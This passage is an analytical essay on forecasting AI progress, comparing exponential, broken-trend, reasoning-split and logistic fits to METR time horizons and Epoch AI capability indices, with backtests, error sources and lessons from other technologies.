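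METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the errors in the main series. The choice of tasks in the suite causes the largest error, often a factor of two in either direction, and the shape of the success curve matters less. A METR employee, commenting on *How to game the METR plot* in a personal capacity, wrote that many different shapes give the same exponential trend. METR tried about a dozen methods on Claude Opus 4.6, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and the horizons at 50 per cent success differed by a factor of about 1.5. For recent systems in general, reasonable alternatives lowered the horizon by up to 35 per cent.

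In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its success curves. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made all of them too shallow. A shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at shorter tasks for a weak system and at longer tasks for a strong one, so the penalty made growth look slightly faster than it was.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of the staff estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a large error can place a task among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered the horizons of frontier systems by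 about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. A simpler check, capping all tasks at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

An error of this size can reverse a comparison between curves. In the worked example with six systems, a quadratic beat a straight line on AIC by 0.5. Suppose the true horizons are 30 per cent lower for Claude Opus 4.5, 20 per cent lower for GPT-5 and 10 per cent lower for the three systems before it, with GPT-4 unchanged. The line's doubling time rises only from 5.0 to 5.3 months, but the quadratic's curvature falls by 60 per cent, and the line now beats the quadratic on AIC by 1.5.

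Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which would change the shape in the opposite direction. METR's frontier horizons stayed within that range for 19 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 4 minutes) to the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 (29 minutes). If progress were measured by difficulty instead of human time, there would be little of it in those months, and the rise afterward would stand out more. The series would then look less like any single smooth curve and more like the broken trend that Korenblit fitted.

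## Testing the ranking on later data

Later data provide the most direct check on a ranking of growth curves. Expanding-window cross-validation imitates the position of a forecaster who knows only the past:

1. Choose an early stretch of the record, long enough to fit every curve.
2. Fit each curve to that stretch alone and note its forecasts for the points that follow.
3. Measure the errors on the same scale for every curve.
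4. Add the next data point to the stretch, refit the curves and forecast again, until no later points are left.
5. Square each curve's errors, average them and take the square root. The curve with the lowest result ranks first.

The table shows these steps applied to the six METR estimates from the earlier worked example and a seventh, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each forecast uses only the systems released before the one it predicts. The first row is new, and the last two repeat forecasts from that example. The fitting method is unchanged, and all values are in minutes.

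| Systems in the fit | Forecast for | METR's estimate | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPT-5 | 214 | 150 | 198 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 274 | 504 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 400 | 550 |

The root mean square error is 0.58 doublings for the line and 0.44 for the quadratic, so the quadratic ranks first. Without the last row, the errors are 0.39 and 0.47, and the line ranks first. Three forecasts are too few for a stable ranking, especially since the targets are themselves uncertain. METR (2026) puts the usual error of a single horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, or one doubling, which is larger than most of the errors in the table.

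Leaving out points at random is an easier test than predicting later points, because the curve then usually has data on both sides of the gap. A line fitted to the other six systems, including the two later ones, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 194 minutes, while a line fitted only to the four earlier systems gives 150 minutes. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removes a random 20 per cent of METR's points several thousand times and compares a single line with a broken one by BIC. The broken line scores better, so its advantage does not depend on a few points. But the remaining 80 per cent nearly always include systems from after the break, which a forecaster working before it would not have had.

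Even with an expanding window, early forecasts can depend on later data. This happens when an analyst decides from the whole record that it has three waves and then fits three waves to every window, or when the analyst chooses a break date in hindsight. Revised data cause a milder version of the problem, since METR's current estimates for old systems come from tasks and corrections made in 2026.

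### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test of this kind on AI capabilities. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, with the same two anchors as the ECI
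- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a system gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by unweighted least squares. In the table, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation. The parameter counts follow from the formulas.

| Curve | Formula | k |
|---|---|---|
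| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning systems, another for the rest | 4 |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a break, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c at least 0 | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c at least 0 | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct), with c above 0 | 3 |
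| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, the single line stands for steady doubling there, and the exponential stands for double exponential growth.

The choice of data points can affect the ranking too, so Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The first keeps only systems that beat all earlier ones, and the second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third turns the first into a daily series by carrying the best score forward until a better system appears. The fourth draws straight lines between consecutive records, so that a burst of small releases does not look like faster progress. For the first two, Epoch AI averaged the errors both per release and per day, which gives six rankings for each measure and 24 in all.

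The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. This gave each curve at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the window ended. It chose the six-month error as the main score in advance, so it could not pick a distance afterwards because it favoured a particular curve.

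To check how stable each ranking was, Epoch AI re-ranked the curves after dropping one observation at a time or, in the daily series, a block of 10 per cent of the days. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve therefore qualified if removing even one of them put it ahead of the winner. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate and does not present it as a formal test.

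The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the curves that bend upwards also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The single line did best on WeirdML. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

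### How much the test can settle

The result is good evidence that progress on three of the measures sped up after 2023. It is much weaker evidence about a plateau, because the list contains no logistic curve and the limits on c and p stop the smooth curves from bending downwards. The broken line and the reasoning split can show a slowdown, but neither has a ceiling. Testing whether progress is levelling off would require adding a logistic curve and running the windows again.

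The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. The first reasoning systems came out in September 2024, so the earliest windows for the ECI and the time horizon contained no data for fitting a separate reasoning line. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have used this curve or known that the distinction would matter. This objection is weaker from 2025 on, because almost every leading system was by then a reasoning system and the curve had become an ordinary line through recent points.

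There are also fewer independent tests than windows. When a curve is scored on the six months after each window, a system released in June counts in every window that ends between the previous December and June, so one large miss affects several averages. The measures overlap too, since FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The series with straight lines between records may also include later data in the fit, because a window that ends between two records contains part of the rise to the second unless Epoch AI rebuilt the series for each window.

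WeirdML is the exception, for at least two possible reasons. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their systems for such tight conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems, too few to detect a break reliably. Progress on WeirdML can still be fast even if the trend is steady. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results of ten successive leading models into time horizons, using language models' guesses of how long a human researcher would take. The horizon doubles every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is close to the 5.0-month doubling time of the line fitted earlier to six of METR's estimates. Because the human times are guesses, the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

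By September 2026, Epoch AI had several more months of ECI scores. The best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for systems without reasoning. The ratio of 2.3 agrees with the April result, and the newer scores show no sign that the reasoning line is bending up or down.

### A backtest from September 2024

Ho and colleagues had already tried a single forecast of this kind. They fitted a straight line to the capability scores of the best systems up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly below the actual scores. They chose that date because it falls just before the first reasoning systems appeared, which makes it about the worst moment to extrapolate from.

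"Slightly" describes the error on the capability scale. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, the time horizon is proportional to exp(3.69C), where C is capability, so a shortfall of 0.2 units in C roughly halves the predicted horizon. The backtest also covered only a line, from one bad starting date, so it doesn't show whether an exponential or logistic curve would have done better.

The forecast that Ho and colleagues made in late 2025 has held up so far. They expected the best score to rise by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is 13 points a year on the ECI, with a range of 11 to 16, when converted using the two systems that anchor that index. Epoch AI later measured a rise of 14 points a year, which is within the range, although the data behind the forecast already covered about half of the period Epoch AI measured.

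They also looked for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. A strict threshold was reasonable because, on simulated records with no acceleration, the method still detected one in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions.

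Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, but puts the break in METR's series in October. April is five months before the first reasoning system, which seems to count against the idea that reasoning caused the speed-up. The early date may be a result of the fitted curve's shape. The curve consists of two connected lines, so it cannot include a jump and can only approximate a sudden rise by bending before it happens.

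### What happened with other technologies

AI has a short record, so results from similar tests in other fields are useful. The best-known test is by Nagy and colleagues (2013), who used the costs of 62 technologies. They hid the later part of each record and checked which formula predicted it best. The formulas included Moore's law in its general form, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the results quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew in proportion to the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5 per cent a year, so the logarithmic error itself grew more than proportionally.

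Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to separate because production often grows exponentially too, and then they predict the same thing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their forecasts from five-year windows and found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. For most of those technologies, choosing carefully between the two formulas would have reduced the errors very little, because they came from changes in the technology that neither formula included.

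Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's change is a steady trend plus a shock that never fades. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent with variance K. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead then faces an error with variance

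K(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the sum of the future shocks, and the second from the error in the estimated trend. That error has a variance of K/m, and its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to τ. With m = 5, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.1 times that of a single year's shock after one year, 3.2 times after five years and 5.5 times after ten. The forecaster also has to estimate K, which for m = 5 doubles the expected squared error in units of the estimated K.

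The full version of Farmer and Lafond's model allows each shock to be correlated with the one before. They tested it on 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates. After they adjusted the errors for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors roughly followed a single distribution. This is more useful to a forecaster than knowing which curve ranked first, because it gives a tested estimate of how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. Whether forecast errors for AI benchmark scores follow the same distribution is an open question.

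These studies compared steady trends and included no S-curves. The record is worse for S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues quote Meade and Islam (1998), who simulated data from known growth processes and then tried to identify which process had produced them. Meade and Islam could check their answers because they knew the true process, which is not possible with records of AI progress. They concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance" for choosing the curve.

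The drift of early midpoint estimates towards the present, described earlier, also appears in what is effectively an expanding-window test. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and refitted the logistic curve as the outbreak grew. The estimated midpoint moved forward with the date of the forecast until the outbreak reached its actual midpoint. Forecasts of peak oil have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert put the peak of American production around 1970 and the world peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasts have repeatedly placed the world peak in the near future, while production has kept rising. Oil forecasters also have the advantage of knowing that the total amount is finite.

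### Notable AI systems after 2023

Jin and colleagues used data that ended in 2023, so their parameters imply forecasts for years that have since passed. The table compares these forecasts with an exponential curve with a free starting level, reconstructed from the same data. The curve grows by about 13 per cent a year. All figures in the table are approximate.

| Year | Multi-logistic total | New that year | Exponential total | New that year |
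|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 866 | 95 | 880 | 110 |
| 2025 | 962 | 96 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 2026 | 1,057 | 95 | 1,140 | 140 |
| 2030 | 1,381 | 70 | 1,910 | 230 |

The two curves' predicted totals for 2026 differ by only 8 per cent, although one curve is past its midpoint and the other never slows. A small change in what Epoch AI counts as notable could therefore reverse the result of the test. The count will also change under the same rules, both because of higher spending and because papers need time to become highly cited. Because of that citation lag, counts for the latest years always start too low and rise later. The lag would also have made growth up to 2023 look slower than it was, which pulls the midpoint of a logistic fit towards the present.

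A fair check would use the yearly additions from a single later edition of the data. If Jin and colleagues are right, the additions for 2024, 2025 and 2026 should be almost equal once citations have accumulated. If the exponential curve is closer, each year's additions should be about an eighth larger than the previous year's. Jin and colleagues planned to refit their curve every year with new data, but a test needs the old parameters, because a refitted curve always passes close to the latest points.

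The forecasts for individual fields are bolder and easier to refute. For computation and language, the fitted curve reaches its midpoint in early 2022 and has a ceiling of 34,420 papers, which implies about 4,000 new papers in 2023 and 2,300 in 2026. The curve for computer vision has a ceiling of 82,496 and implies a fall from about 8,900 new papers to 5,300 over the same years. If either field produced more papers in 2026 than in 2023, its fitted decline was wrong. The exact counting rule matters little for this test, provided it is the same in both years.

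Existing data can already test one such forecast. Suppose someone in 2000, when the total was about 66 systems, had known the first two waves exactly and assumed, as Jin and colleagues do for the third, that no further wave would follow. They would have forecast a plateau at 79 systems, the sum of the two waves' ceilings. The total passed that level around 2004 and reached about 770 by 2023. A real fit in 2000 would have given somewhat different numbers, but it could not have included the third wave, which had barely begun.

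### A ceiling of four hours

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first system to pass the four-hour ceiling of Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the task suite then in use, but the confidence interval began below 2 hours, so this estimate alone was not enough to refute the curve. METR's later estimates were 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

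Those two figures come from the newer Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which gives higher values for some systems. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, or 56 per cent. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 is at roughly twice that adjusted ceiling, though the lower end of its interval is 5 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview is at more than two and a half times the ceiling. The single logistic curve has failed, and the change of tasks cannot explain all of its error.

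Ge and colleagues' two-part curve needs its own test because it puts the midpoint of reasoning ability a year later, on 6 June 2026. They note that it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off. Measurements from the first half of 2026 therefore cannot separate the two curves by shape, but they can show whether both were too low. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend, which doubles about every seven months, gives roughly 2.6 hours for February 2026, or about 4 hours after the same adjustment for the new suite. That is a third of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so later data count against the slow exponential as well as the plateau.

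The formula also limits how far the two-part curve can still rise. Reasoning multiplies basic ability by 1 + γ₂r, and r goes from one half at the midpoint to 1 at the ceiling. Over that stretch the multiplier grows by

(1 + γ₂) / (1 + γ₂/2)

which is less than 2 for any γ₂. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024. If it had been growing at about the long-run rate, it had roughly a sixth left to gain by June 2026. The exponential gives about 4 hours for that month, so the two-part curve should level off below about 9 hours, or 14 hours on the new suite.

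Claude Mythos Preview is already above that. This counts against the two-part curve but does not yet refute it, because the margin is small, the conversion between suites is rough, and METR does not trust its own figures beyond 16 hours. Horizons measured on a suite with longer tasks would settle the question quickly, provided METR also runs some of the older systems on it.

### Can anyone call the bend?

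Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the single logistic curve as his main example in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects that forecasters keep predicting that the end will come at the time of their own analysis. Besides solar power, he cites United Nations projections, which have repeatedly shown countries' falling birth rates about to level off.

He would rather forecast from an understanding of the process, as an epidemiologist does with the number of people still susceptible. Where nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If we catch a trend at a random moment of its life, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

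t / (t + T)

where T is its age. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance of an end within two years is then 2/9, or 22 per cent, and there is an even chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. As Alexander states it, the rule forecasts when a trend will next change shape, counting from its last change. According to Epoch AI, the trend changed in 2024, with the first reasoning systems. Counting from September of that year, T was 1.7 years when he wrote, and the chance of another change within two years is 54 per cent. That change could as easily be a further acceleration as a slowdown, so the rule doesn't support a plateau in particular. It also doesn't support seven more years of the present trend.

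His examples also come from a list of failed forecasts. They show that people have repeatedly predicted the bend too early, but not how often such predictions are wrong, because the list omits the correct ones. A plateau forecast would have been right for the airspeed records he charts. Each new kind of engine took over from the last until the record stopped near 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

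That case leads to what seems the best reply to Alexander. If a long exponential consists of many S-curves, as the one for computer chips may, its age is little help in predicting whether another S-curve will follow. That depends on money, computing power and ideas, which a forecaster can study directly. Ge and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, and Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau to say what will cause it.

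More data will not necessarily make it easier to tell a logistic curve from an exponential or to estimate its ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, and that with independent noise, enough points will eventually distinguish it from an exponential. But AI measurements are imperfect and their errors persist from one system to the next, so another year of data may repeat the same error and leave the ceiling as uncertain as before.
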